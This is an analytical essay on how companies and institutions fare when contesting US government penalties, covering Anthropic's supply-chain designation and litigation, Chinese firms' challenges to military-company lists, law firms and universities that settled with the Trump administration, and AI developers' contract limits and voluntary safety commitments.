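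On 14 January 2021, six days before President Trump's first term ended, the Department put the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". An executive order barred Americans from investing in companies on the list. Xiaomi sued within weeks, and Judge Rudolph Contreras granted it a preliminary injunction on 12 March. The Department had relied largely on an award from the Chinese government to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. Contreras found this evidence far too weak, and he accepted that Xiaomi faced serious damage to its reputation and losses it could not recover. Luokung won a similar order on 5 May. That month the new administration agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

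Unlike Anthropic, Xiaomi had time to get a ruling before the main legal penalty began. The ban on buying its shares was due to start about sixty days after the listing, and the judge ruled three days before that date. The listing had already hurt Xiaomi's share price and reputation, but the ban never took effect.

Congress has since replaced that list with the section 1260H list, named after the law that created it. Companies on it cannot contract with the Department and lose access to some other federal money. Later challengers did much worse at first. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and the drone maker DJI both lost in the federal trial court in Washington in 2025. According to the law firm White & Case, the judge in DJI's case held that damage to the company's reputation and a potential loss of business did not amount to a constitutional violation, partly because DJI could still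 operate.

Both companies appealed, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on the two cases within four days in August 2026. Hesai won its appeal. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), Judge Garcia held for a unanimous panel that the Secretary should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. The government had argued that a company with advance notice might hide its links to Beijing. The judges saw no sign that Hesai would, especially as it had already been on the list. They also refused to call the mistake harmless, because nobody could know what Hesai would have said or whether it would have mattered.

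Five weeks later, the majority of a different panel of the same court rejected Anthropic's due process claim, because the Department had promptly given its reasons after the exclusion and let the company contest them. The cases differ in that the Department had claimed an emergency in Anthropic's. But the contrast suggests that a company's chances depend partly on which judges it gets, and it cannot know that when it decides whether to hold out.

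DJI won only in part. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the panel rejected its claim to a prior hearing because DJI had argued only that the label shut it out of its trade. The judges noted that DJI remained the market leader, citing testimony that it held 90% of the global consumer drone market. Its success under the penalty counted against it in court, as Anthropic's downloads did. DJI had failed to develop the argument that won Hesai's case four days later, that the label automatically disqualified the company from government contracts.

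The panel sent one issue back to the trial court. That court had approved a finding about DJI's contribution to China's defence industry, although the Department had blacked out its whole explanation. The ruling does not take DJI off the list (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). Hesai's victory did not remove it from the list either, according to *Litigator of the Week* (2026), an article hosted by DJI's law firm.

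The Department also kept renewing the listings while the courts were considering them. It withdrew Hesai's first listing in October 2024 and immediately issued a new one, which Hesai had to challenge. It listed DJI again in January 2025, and both companies again in June 2026, after the appeals court had heard their arguments. The D.C. Circuit held that the new lists did not make the old cases pointless. But if an agency can replace its decision every year and courts need two years to review one, the decision under review may always have been replaced by the time they rule.

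Courts can also act quickly. The Department added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, to the list on 8 June 2026. WuXi sued three days later and asked for a preliminary injunction on 29 June, which Judge James Boasberg granted on 7 August. *药明康德挑战1260H认定获得“阶段性胜利”，美国当地法院批准初步禁令申请* (陈, 2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper, describes one embarrassing error. The Department believed that a fund linked to a state aerospace company owned 5.32% of WuXi, when in fact WuXi's shares made up 5.32% of the fund's assets. WuXi put the fund's stake in the company at about 0.001%. Boasberg also found that customers and suppliers had already ended contracts. He set the bond at $1 and refused to suspend the injunction for an appeal.

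The Department took WuXi off the list in November. It reserved the right to put the company back, according to Zhang's *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (2026), published by the Chinese state-affiliated Global Times. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026) reports that the judge had said the Department could list WuXi again if it explained its evidence accurately.

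| Company and label | Label announced | First ruling in the company's favour | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, section 3252 | 27 February 2026 | Preliminary injunction, 26 March 2026 | 27 days, or 34 until it took effect |
| Xiaomi, 2021 list | 14 January 2021 | Preliminary injunction, 12 March 2021 | 57 days |
| WuXi AppTec, section 1260H | 8 June 2026 | Preliminary injunction, 7 August 2026 | 60 days |
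| Luokung, 2021 list | 14 January 2021 | Preliminary injunction, 5 May 2021 | 111 days |
| Hesai, section 1260H | 31 January 2024 | Appeal, 18 August 2026; still listed | About 30 months |
| DJI, section 1260H | October 2022 | Part of its appeal, 14 August 2026; still listed | About 46 months |
| Anthropic, section 4713 | 27 February 2026 | None by 20 November 2026 | More than 266 days |

DJI's wait is partly its own doing, because it spent two years asking the Department to remove it before it sued.

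### What are the odds?

In these cases, companies that won interim relief got it within one to four months of the label. The others waited much longer for a final ruling, and winning did not always end the penalty. So for a company deciding whether to hold out, whether it can get interim relief matters more than how long lawsuits take on average.

Four of the five requests for interim relief succeeded, but five is very few, and companies with weak cases may not have asked. The successful Chinese companies also benefited from poor work by the Department. A judge can see in a few weeks that an official has misread a percentage, but needs longer to decide what "manipulate" means in a statute that no court has interpreted. The D.C. Circuit declined to decide that question in April. An agency that prepares its file more carefully may be harder to stop quickly, even if its legal theory is no better.

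Trial judges granted all four of the successful requests. The D.C. Circuit issued the one refusal, under section 4713, which requires a company to start in that court. The official chooses which statute to use, and so has some influence over which court hears the request and how likely the company is to get early relief. A cautious company would have to plan for the D.C. Circuit being less receptive, though one refusal, particularly one made during a war, doesn't prove that it always would be.

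The earlier example shows roughly how likely interim relief must be for the company to hold out. Suppose that the company recovers none of its losses and values its commitment at $130 million, as before. In a case it would win, it gets either interim relief after two months, about as long as Xiaomi and WuXi waited, or a final ruling after seven months, about as long as the D.C. Circuit took. Holding out costs about $116 million with interim relief and $152 million without it, so the company holds out only if it puts the chance of interim relief above 61%. If it would otherwise wait thirty months, as Hesai did, the cost without interim relief rises to about $280 million and the required chance rises to 91%.

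With a seven-month alternative, a company that expects a 70% chance of interim relief keeps its promise. It breaks the promise if its lawyers warn that visibly standing firm will make the harm look merely financial and so cut that chance to 55%.

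## What does a company get back if it wins late?

A company that gets no interim relief, or gets it for only part of the penalty, has to wait for the final judgment and accept whatever remedy it can provide. Anthropic won a final judgment on 27 August 2026, six months after the posts by Trump and Hegseth. The judgment cancelled one of the two designations and secured Anthropic's right to compete for work at civilian agencies. It included no money, because courts cannot award damages in this kind of case.

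### What the August judgment changed

By the summer the government had given up much of its original case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its August order that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because of how the company had behaved in the press. Judge Lin held that the penalties were retaliation for protected speech, that the government should have heard Anthropic before imposing them, and that Hegseth had gone beyond what section 3252 allows and acted arbitrarily. She also found that the Department and eight other agencies had issued unlawful orders to stop using Claude.

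Anthropic lost on a few points. The judge thought it had barely developed its argument that the President had no authority at all to order a government-wide ban. One claim failed against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because they had taken only provisional steps.

The government also argued that its procedural mistakes were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. The judge answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind with more complete information. The D.C. Circuit majority took the opposite view four weeks later.

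Judge Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration that the government had acted unlawfully, a ruling setting aside the designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and a permanent injunction forbidding the agencies to carry out the President's order. She left the exact terms to a separate order. She needed the injunction because setting aside the Department's decisions would not have affected the President's order.

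The government wanted the judge to send the designation back to the Department for correction and leave it in force in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit had done for Hesai and the Iranian exile group. She refused because those cases involved only procedural mistakes, while Hegseth had also misapplied the statute. She also refused to delay the new injunction by even seven days, because the government had obeyed the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it.

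The judgment mainly gave Anthropic protection that no longer depended on a temporary order. Little changed immediately, because the March injunction had already suspended the same measures. The Department was still free to stop buying from Anthropic, and the judgment did not affect the section 4713 designation. Two weeks later, the Department had almost finished moving its classified work to other suppliers, and the judgment gave Anthropic no way to win that work back.

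The government normally has sixty days to appeal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, described the state of the litigation on 26 October, the sixtieth day after the order. She mentions Anthropic's request for a rehearing in Washington but no government appeal against the California judgment.

### Suing the government for money

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States for money unless Congress has consented. Congress has consented many times, but each consent has limits, and most of the harm to Anthropic falls outside them.

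The Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic used to challenge the designation, allows suits for "relief other than money damages". The Supreme Court has read this to permit some orders to pay money. In *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988), it let a state recover Medicaid funds because the state was asking for payments that the law entitled it to. The main contractor on an Army project owed $46,586 to a subcontractor, Blue Fox, and the Army had not required a bond that would have covered the debt. In *Department of the Army v. Blue Fox* (1999), the Court held that Blue Fox could not recover the money from the Army, because it would be compensation for a loss. Money for deals that Anthropic lost because customers were frightened would also be compensation for a loss, so Anthropic could not recover it under the Act.

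Besides contract claims, the Court of Federal Claims can hear some constitutional claims, but only under provisions that require the government to pay. These include the guarantee of compensation for property the government takes but, according to the appeals court that reviews its decisions, not the guarantees of free speech and due process. The compensation guarantee rarely covers lost business. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate at a low price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output and told it not to fill the order. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and so owed the buyer nothing.

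Anthropic could still claim under its own federal contracts. The best-known one was worth up to $200 million, but that amount was not guaranteed. Most federal contracts let the government end them for its own convenience. The government then pays for the work done and the cost of winding up, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the remaining work. A supplier can get more by proving that officials ended the contract in bad faith, but courts presume good faith and require strong evidence to overcome that presumption. The government told Judge Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's contracts, so in August there may have been little to claim for.

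A company that wants both an injunction and money faces a further delay. Federal law bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case if the company already has a suit pending elsewhere on substantially the same facts. A penalised company will naturally try to stop the penalty first, so it may have to finish that case, including any appeals, before it can sue for money.

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many ordinary wrongs by its employees, such as careless driving, but Congress excluded libel, slander, misrepresentation and interference with contracts. A company would most naturally bring those claims if an official publicly called it a danger and told its customers to leave.

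Suing the officials themselves is no easier. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to seek damages from federal narcotics agents who had searched his home unlawfully. It has since all but stopped extending that decision. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper said that a border agent had retaliated against him for complaining to the agent's superiors. All nine justices agreed that he could not seek damages for retaliation against his speech. Presidents are completely immune from damages for their official acts. If a company sues another federal official for defamation, the government can usually take the official's place as defendant, and the exclusion for libel then ends the case.

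Finally, a company that beats the government can recover legal fees under the Equal Access to Justice Act if the government's position was not substantially justified. The company must have at most 500 employees and a net worth of at most $7 million, and the Act caps the hourly rate well below what a large law firm charges. Many AI start-ups would fail the net worth test after their first large round of investment. Courts can also award fees against a government that has acted in bad faith, regardless of the company's size. Judge Lin cited a case that calls pretext "the paradigm of agency bad faith", but she was deciding which evidence she could consider, and a request for fees would raise a separate question.

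One argument for limits like these is that government decisions damage businesses every day, and if officials knew that each mistake could cost the Treasury billions, they might be too slow to exclude a supplier that really was dangerous. But the limits also mean that the government owes no more for an unlawful penalty that lasts two years than for one that lasts a month. They are why the repayment share r in the model of the company's choice is close to zero for everything except money due under a federal contract.

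### What Anthropic said it had lost by March

Anthropic's executives said in sworn declarations for the March hearing that the company had lost three deals worth over $180 million in total. They also said that more than one hundred business customers had contacted the company, "expressing deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with Anthropic. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

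Government customers were also leaving. Some agencies dropped Claude on the first weekend, and the Department of Homeland Security moved to use its firewalls to block staff from accessing it. The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The largest figures were forecasts. Anthropic expected to lose hundreds of millions to several billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It also expected revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Department to fall by 50% to 100%.

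The government did not offer evidence against these figures, so the court treated them as undisputed. But nobody outside the company had audited them, and a company asking for an injunction has an incentive to choose a pessimistic forecast. The deals and the partner are the firmest evidence because they involve events that had already happened, whereas a worried call from a customer may not lead to any loss. The forecast of billions assumed that the full ban would remain in force, but a court suspended most of it after 34 days, so the forecast can no longer be tested.

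### How could a post with no legal effect do damage?

Hegseth's ban on contractors had been online for twenty-five days when the government's lawyer told the judge that it had no legal effect. By then, several law firms had sent clients alerts suggesting that defence contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic and have alternatives ready. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

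Replacing Claude may have been a reasonable choice for the contractors, even if the ban was unlawful. Suppose that a contractor makes $50 million a year from military work, and that replacing Claude would cost it $500,000. Replacing Claude is then worthwhile if the contractor sees more than a 1% chance of losing a year's military work by keeping it. Even a lawyer who is certain that the ban is unlawful cannot promise that the chance is below 1%, because the Department can enforce the ban without going to court. As Judge Lin pointed out, it can quietly decline to give the contractor more work. The contractor also gains very little by standing up for its AI supplier when several others sell similar products.

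The formal letter was much narrower than the post. Amodei (2026) told customers on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the designation applied only to Claude's use "as a direct part of" contracts with the Department. He was probably right about the letter. But Hegseth had not withdrawn the post, and a cautious contractor could reasonably give the Secretary's public announcement more weight than a supplier's reading of the letter.

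In its final briefs, the government asked the court to disregard the post's plain wording, arguing that Hegseth could not have meant to do something he had no authority to do. The judge replied that if a lack of authority put an official's act beyond review, a law that lets courts set aside acts in excess of authority would be pointless. She treated the ban as a real decision and ruled it unlawful.

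That ruling protects Anthropic from the ban in future, but it does nothing about the deals that fell through in March. Anthropic's contracts with those customers were private, so the Court of Federal Claims could not compensate it for losing them, and the exclusions for libel and interference with contracts would defeat most other claims. Anthropic would also struggle to prove which government statement had frightened off a particular customer, because the President's order and the Secretary's post appeared little more than an hour apart. Losses caused by an official's words are therefore about the hardest kind to recover, even though officials can make such statements without any paperwork and the damage can occur before a judge reviews them.

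### Did the penalties cripple Anthropic?

The August order says that the penalties threatened to "cripple" Anthropic, but they did not. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which implies roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Growth was therefore fastest in the quarter that began a month after the posts. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, compared with the $18 billion projected in February for the whole year.

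Members of the public were interested too, judging by Claude's second place in the App Store. Investors also stayed, although Dean Ball had feared they would leave. By early June the company was valued at close to $1 trillion (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*), after a $65 billion funding round (Particle News, *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*). On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and it ended its first trading day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, based on figures in the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

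The government used the earlier part of this growth to argue that Anthropic had not suffered. Judge Lin gave it "little evidentiary value" because her injunction had by then suspended the measures. Her reasoning is strong for the President's order and the ban on contractors, which were in force for only five weeks, because growth after they stopped cannot show what they would have done if they had continued. It is weaker for the penalty as a whole, because the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. Anthropic more than doubled its revenue in a single quarter while Claude was barred from defence contracts, so it seems fair to conclude that this company could survive the narrower designation comfortably.

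The amount Anthropic lost because of the designation is unknown, because there is no record of what it would have earned without the penalty. If it would otherwise have taken in $19 billion in the third quarter, it lost $2 billion in those three months. But it is also possible that the publicity brought in more business than the designation drove away.

Customers who left Claude presumably went to Anthropic's competitors, raising their revenue while lowering Anthropic's, so comparing the companies would not settle this. It would be better to compare how spending changed after February among Anthropic customers that hold Pentagon contracts and among similar customers that do not. Anthropic has the data but has not published such a comparison.

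Anthropic's loss may have been smaller than the value of the lost deals. Particle News reported that demand had strained the company's supply of computing power. A company short of computing power can sell what one customer gives up to the next customer, losing only some time and perhaps a better price.

### What the company told investors

A company has different incentives when it sells shares. Exaggerating its losses would lower the share price, and hiding them could get it sued. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An earlier version seen by Reuters covered the President's order and the designation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the earlier version's warning that the company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable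 to these events".

The word "may" is weak evidence that Anthropic did not think it had suffered a material loss of revenue by October. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true, and Anthropic's lawyers would know this. The evidence is weak because lawyers draft these warnings defensively and "material" is relative to the size of the business. A loss of $180 million is about one day's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

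The prospectus is similarly tentative about reputation, warning that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. According to Nolan, it adds that customers could delay buying, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The harm from those contract demands would not show up as lost revenue, since the customer would stay, but on worse terms for Anthropic. The filing also describes a second dispute with the government. In June the Department of Commerce restricted exports of two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers until the restrictions ended. With two disputes in one year, it would be difficult to tell which had made a customer nervous.

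### Why a smaller company might fare worse

Rapid growth makes a loss easier to survive, but no smaller. Suppose two developers each lose customers who were paying $10 million a month. The first was adding $10 million of monthly revenue every month, so it returns to its old level in one month. The second was adding $500,000, so it needs twenty months. Both remain $10 million a month below where they would have been, and neither will get that money back. But only the second has to dismiss staff or borrow while it recovers, and by the time of a judgment six months later, it would have regained less than a third of the lost business.

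The same losses would also hurt a smaller developer more. For one with revenue of $20 million a quarter, deals worth $180 million would equal more than two years' revenue. Such a company may also depend on a handful of customers. If most of them are defence contractors, the 50–100% fall that Anthropic forecast for one part of its business would apply to nearly all of the smaller company's business. The company would have no popular app to attract sympathetic members of the public, and it would still have to pay for lawsuits in two courts, with little chance of recovering the fees.

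A company whose survival was threatened by the penalty might have a better claim to interim relief. Without that relief, the final judgment would be worth much less to it than Anthropic's was, because a company that has already closed or sold itself to a competitor has little use for the right to compete for government contracts.

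## Have institutions under the same pressure given way before courts ruled?

In the spring of 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against five large American law firms and let others know they might be next. Four of the five sued, and within a week of each order a judge had blocked most of it. Nine firms made deals with the President instead. Seven of the nine signed after three judges had ruled against him, when they had good reason to expect quick help from a court.

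### The law firms

The orders targeted law firms associated with Trump's political rivals. According to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, they were meant to strip lawyers of security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel government contracts. They also required agencies to make contractors disclose any business they did with the targeted firms. Clients who wanted federal work therefore had a reason to find other lawyers, much as defence contractors later had a reason to drop Claude.

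Perkins Coie sued on 11 March over the 6 March order against it and got a restraining order the next day. Jenner & Block and WilmerHale each got a restraining order on the day they sued, and Susman Godfrey got one four days after suing. All four firms won in the trial court, 57 to 79 days after the orders against them.

Paul Weiss received a very similar order on 14 March, two days after the judge protected Perkins Coie. On 20 March the firm promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and Trump withdrew the order. Techdirt's *Paul Weiss's Shameful Surrender Makes Every Lawyer There Complicit* (2025) found the timing especially damning. But the firm's chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that he had prepared a lawsuit and decided that winning the first round in court would not solve his main problem, which was that clients already saw the firm as "persona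 non grata" with the administration. Competitors were also trying to recruit its clients and lawyers.

If Karp was right, most of what Paul Weiss stood to lose was K in the model, the loss that no ruling can reverse, so a faster court would have done little for the firm. But he had an obvious interest in making the deal look unavoidable. The firms that sued also survived, and Perkins Coie was healthy enough to announce a merger with the international firm Ashurst that November. Still, a firm whose clients need the government's approval for mergers may lose clients more easily than a firm that mostly argues in court. Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins and Simpson Thacher all do a great deal of merger work, and all three made deals with the government. An AI developer that needs export licences is partly like these firms, because its business also depends on government approval.

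None of the eight firms that followed Paul Weiss had received an order. Associated Press' *Trump reaches deals with 5 law firms* (2025) described the last five as settling to avoid the prospect of one. The pledges grew, as ABA Journal's *Executive Branch* recorded, from Paul Weiss's $40 million to $100 million from each of the next three firms and $125 million from each of four of the last five. The other, Cadwalader, pledged $100 million, which brings the total to $940 million. Above the Law's *There's No Absolution for Biglaw Firms Suing the Administration* (2025) gives the same figure.

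Giving way was cheap for firms of this size. Kirkland took in about $8.8 billion in 2024, so its pledge was worth roughly 1.4% of one year's revenue, and large firms do a lot of free work anyway. By November 2026 it had provided at least $11.8 million of free work to federal agencies, including about $4 million for the Commerce Department and $2.2 million for the Defense Department, according to ABA Journal's *Kirkland provided $11.8M in free legal work for Trump administration* (2026). Kirkland turned down other requests, such as work on renaming the Kennedy Center. It may also count free work for other clients towards its pledge, so nobody outside the firm can say how much it still owes. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *After One Law Firm Reveals Being Coerced into Providing $11.8 Million* (2026) accuses other firms of stonewalling the lawmakers who asked.

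The deals may have harmed the firms' potential clients more than the firms themselves. Law360's *How Nonprofits Are Adjusting To A New Pro Bono Landscape* quotes nonprofit leaders as saying that some large firms now avoid cases against the federal government. But Above the Law reported that several of the firms had since worked against the administration, including Milbank, which cut its rates to represent so-called sanctuary cities. Masnick (2026), in *paul weiss*, relays the legal commentator David Lat's view that the firms that settled had not fared that badly. A firm can keep its profits and some of its independence and still become a less reliable choice for someone who wants to sue the government.

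Whether most of the targeted firms gave way depends on which firms we count. Nine of the thirteen that received an order or made a deal gave way, but only one of the five that received an order did, probably because firms that are ready to settle do so before they receive one. Both counts leave out firms that neither received an order nor made a deal. In March 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, sent twenty firms letters demanding information about their diversity programmes. Twelve of them never made a deal with Trump or sued over an order. They may have kept all their commitments or quietly dropped some.

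The four firms that sued are still in litigation. The Justice Department told the appeals court on 2 March 2026 that it would abandon its appeals, then reversed that decision within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. The D.C. Circuit heard argument on 14 May. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* predicted a ruling within weeks, but the court does not appear to have issued one by late November. One of the three judges was Neomi Rao, who joined the majority against Anthropic in September. A lawyer following the case thought the government's best hopes were winning a dissent from Rao and reviving the part of the orders that revoked security clearances.

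### Columbia and Harvard

Universities had to wait longer for a court to rule than the law firms did, and fewer of them fought. On 7 March 2025 the administration cancelled about $400 million of Columbia University's federal grants and contracts, accusing it of tolerating antisemitism. A week later it sent Columbia a list of demands, including new disciplinary rules and outside control of an academic department. Columbia agreed to most of them on 21 March and never sued. Two faculty unions did sue, but in June a judge dismissed their case, ruling that they lacked standing.

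Columbia made its first concessions within two weeks, but they did not restore its funding. In April the National Institutes of Health reportedly froze the university's remaining grants. Columbia recovered most of its funding only in July, four months after its first concessions, when it agreed to pay $221 million and accept an outside monitor for three years. Harvard waited about as long for a judge's ruling.

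Harvard received its own demands on 11 April 2025, covering its governance, hiring and admissions. It refused on 14 April, and within hours the government froze about $2.2 billion in grants. Harvard sued a week later. It asked for a fast final ruling rather than a preliminary injunction on the money, and Judge Allison Burroughs ruled on 3 September, 142 days after the freeze. Casey and Thanawala (2026) report in *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* that she found the cuts were illegal retaliation and that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews.

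Harvard could afford to wait for a ruling. It had an endowment of about $53 billion, though donors had restricted the use of much of it. It borrowed $750 million that April and set aside $250 million of its own money to keep research going. But it could not wait when the government tried in May to stop it from enrolling international students, because students who went elsewhere for the autumn would not have come back. Harvard sued the next morning and got a restraining order that day.

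Harvard's first victory is still under appeal. On 5 October 2026, the government asked the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, to overturn it. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) describes the panel as sceptical. The government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, hardly mentioned antisemitism. He argued that Judge Burroughs had no power to restore nearly $2.7 billion in grants because the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. While making this argument, he conceded that "Harvard has a right to billions of dollars from the contracts."

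Harvard has a large advantage over Anthropic because its loss was mostly money under grants it already held. It therefore has a route to repayment even if the First Circuit agrees with Velchik, and r was much closer to 1 than for Anthropic's lost private deals. Harvard also has a clearer statute on its side. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by institutions that take federal money, requires a hearing before an agency cuts off funds. Judge Sandra Lynch remarked that there had been no findings and no investigation in Harvard's case.

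Winning has not ended the pressure on Harvard. In March 2026 the Justice Department filed a separate suit over antisemitism on campus. A judge dismissed it in August, and the government appealed that ruling too.

Harvard, usually cited as an institution that held out, has made limited changes in the direction the government wanted, according to Stoll (2026) in *Harvard Has No Entitlement to Federal Billions, Federal Lawyer Tells Appeals Court*. For example, it renamed its diversity office two weeks after refusing the government's demands. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a university makes such changes because it agrees with some of the criticism or because it wants to soften an opponent. They would need to know this to judge from Harvard's conduct whether its promises are credible.

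Most of the other universities that lost funding and took a clear position made deals. Pennsylvania and Brown settled in July 2025. Cornell agreed to a deal worth $60 million in November, and Northwestern agreed to pay $75 million later that month. Harvard had already won in court by the time Cornell and Northwestern settled. They may have doubted that the victory would survive an appeal, or been unable to go without the money for another five months.

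### What did the other AI companies agree to?

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By May 2026 all of them except Anthropic had accepted some version of "all lawful uses" on classified systems.

xAI was first. Press reports in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum had it accepting the Department's standard for classified work, with no publicly known limits of its own.

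OpenAI's agreement, announced on the night of 27 February, is harder to classify. It lets the Department use the models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI also listed things the models would not do, including mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. A few days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI said it had added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the announcement had been rushed. The limit on weapons is weaker because, in the wording OpenAI published, it applies where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, and the Department writes that policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. OpenAI also supplies the models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safeguards, so it has a technical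 means of enforcement that Anthropic lacked for Claude Gov.

Google signed a contract for classified work in April, according to press reports. The contract reportedly states that the parties do not intend the system to be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. These limits record only what the parties expect, so if the Department decided that a use was lawful and went ahead, Google would seem to have little recourse under the contract.

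On 1 May the Department announced agreements for its classified networks with a larger group that included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The General Services Administration had also proposed a clause for civilian contracts that would require AI suppliers to permit any lawful government purpose. The clause would extend a rule that Hegseth's January memorandum had applied only to his own Department.

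There is little direct evidence that the designation frightened AI companies into giving way, and some evidence against it. It may well have had that effect on some company, and Judge Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice. But OpenAI had already removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024. In February 2025, a year before the ultimatum, Google deleted its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. No official had publicly threatened either company over those promises. Both wanted government business, and both had competitors willing to take it.

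Anthropic's refusal might even have helped OpenAI get better terms. The Department needed a replacement quickly, and OpenAI's staff and users had just watched a competitor refuse to drop two limits that Altman said he shared. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether OpenAI would otherwise have signed a contract without any limits. If it would have, the ultimatum led to one more written restriction on surveillance.

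### The promise Anthropic dropped that week

Anthropic kept its two limits under threat. On 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, it published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its best-known safety commitment.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's set of rules for deciding what safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. The new version drops that unconditional promise and separates the steps Anthropic will take whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic also promises regular public reports on risk. The remaining provision for a pause is much narrower. Anthropic would consider delaying a model if it believed both that it was leading the AI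 race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping training while competitors carried on would not help anyone. The company also argued that scientists had found it harder than expected to tell when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for, and that one company could not meet the strictest security standards alone. A person familiar with the matter told CNN that there was no connection with the Pentagon.

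The argument for a link rests mostly on timing. Talks with the Department had been going badly for months, so even a policy that took a long time to write could have been written partly with those talks in mind. A company about to fight over two promises might also want to drop a third, especially one that critics in Washington could describe as a plan to hold back American AI.

The case against seems stronger to me — Hegseth had not asked for this change, and it gave him nothing he wanted.

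The Department's complaint was about what its own staff could do with Claude, which the scaling policy does not control. If the revision was meant to appease the Department, it is odd that Anthropic publicly refused the actual demand two days later. Anthropic's stated reasons for the revision would also apply if the Pentagon had never bought a licence. Anthropic had also loosened the policy before. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that the standard no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders.

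There could still be an indirect connection, because one of Anthropic's reasons was that governments had turned away from regulating AI, and the administration that threatened the company had done a lot to bring that about. But a government that declines to regulate is not coercing anyone in the sense used here. The company's position stays the same, and it still faces competitors who have made no such promise.

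Keeping the promise to pause could have hurt Anthropic far more than keeping the two limits. The limits made it lose one large customer and any other business the designation drove away, while a long pause could have made it lose its place among the leading developers. So it makes sense that Anthropic dropped the promise under pressure from competitors but kept the limits under pressure from the Secretary of War. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly, before it had to act on the promise, because a company that means to break a promise does less harm by announcing it early. People who had relied on the promise still lost it, and no court order could have restored it.

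### How well do companies keep promises when no one is pressing them?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on ordinary compliance. It scores sixteen companies on eight commitments made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, covering matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting on risks. The paper splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

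The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

The White House had asked these companies for the promises and wanted them kept, and no one was punishing the companies for keeping them. If roughly half of the indicators still went unmet, then a company breaking a promise under pressure is weak evidence that the pressure caused it to do so.

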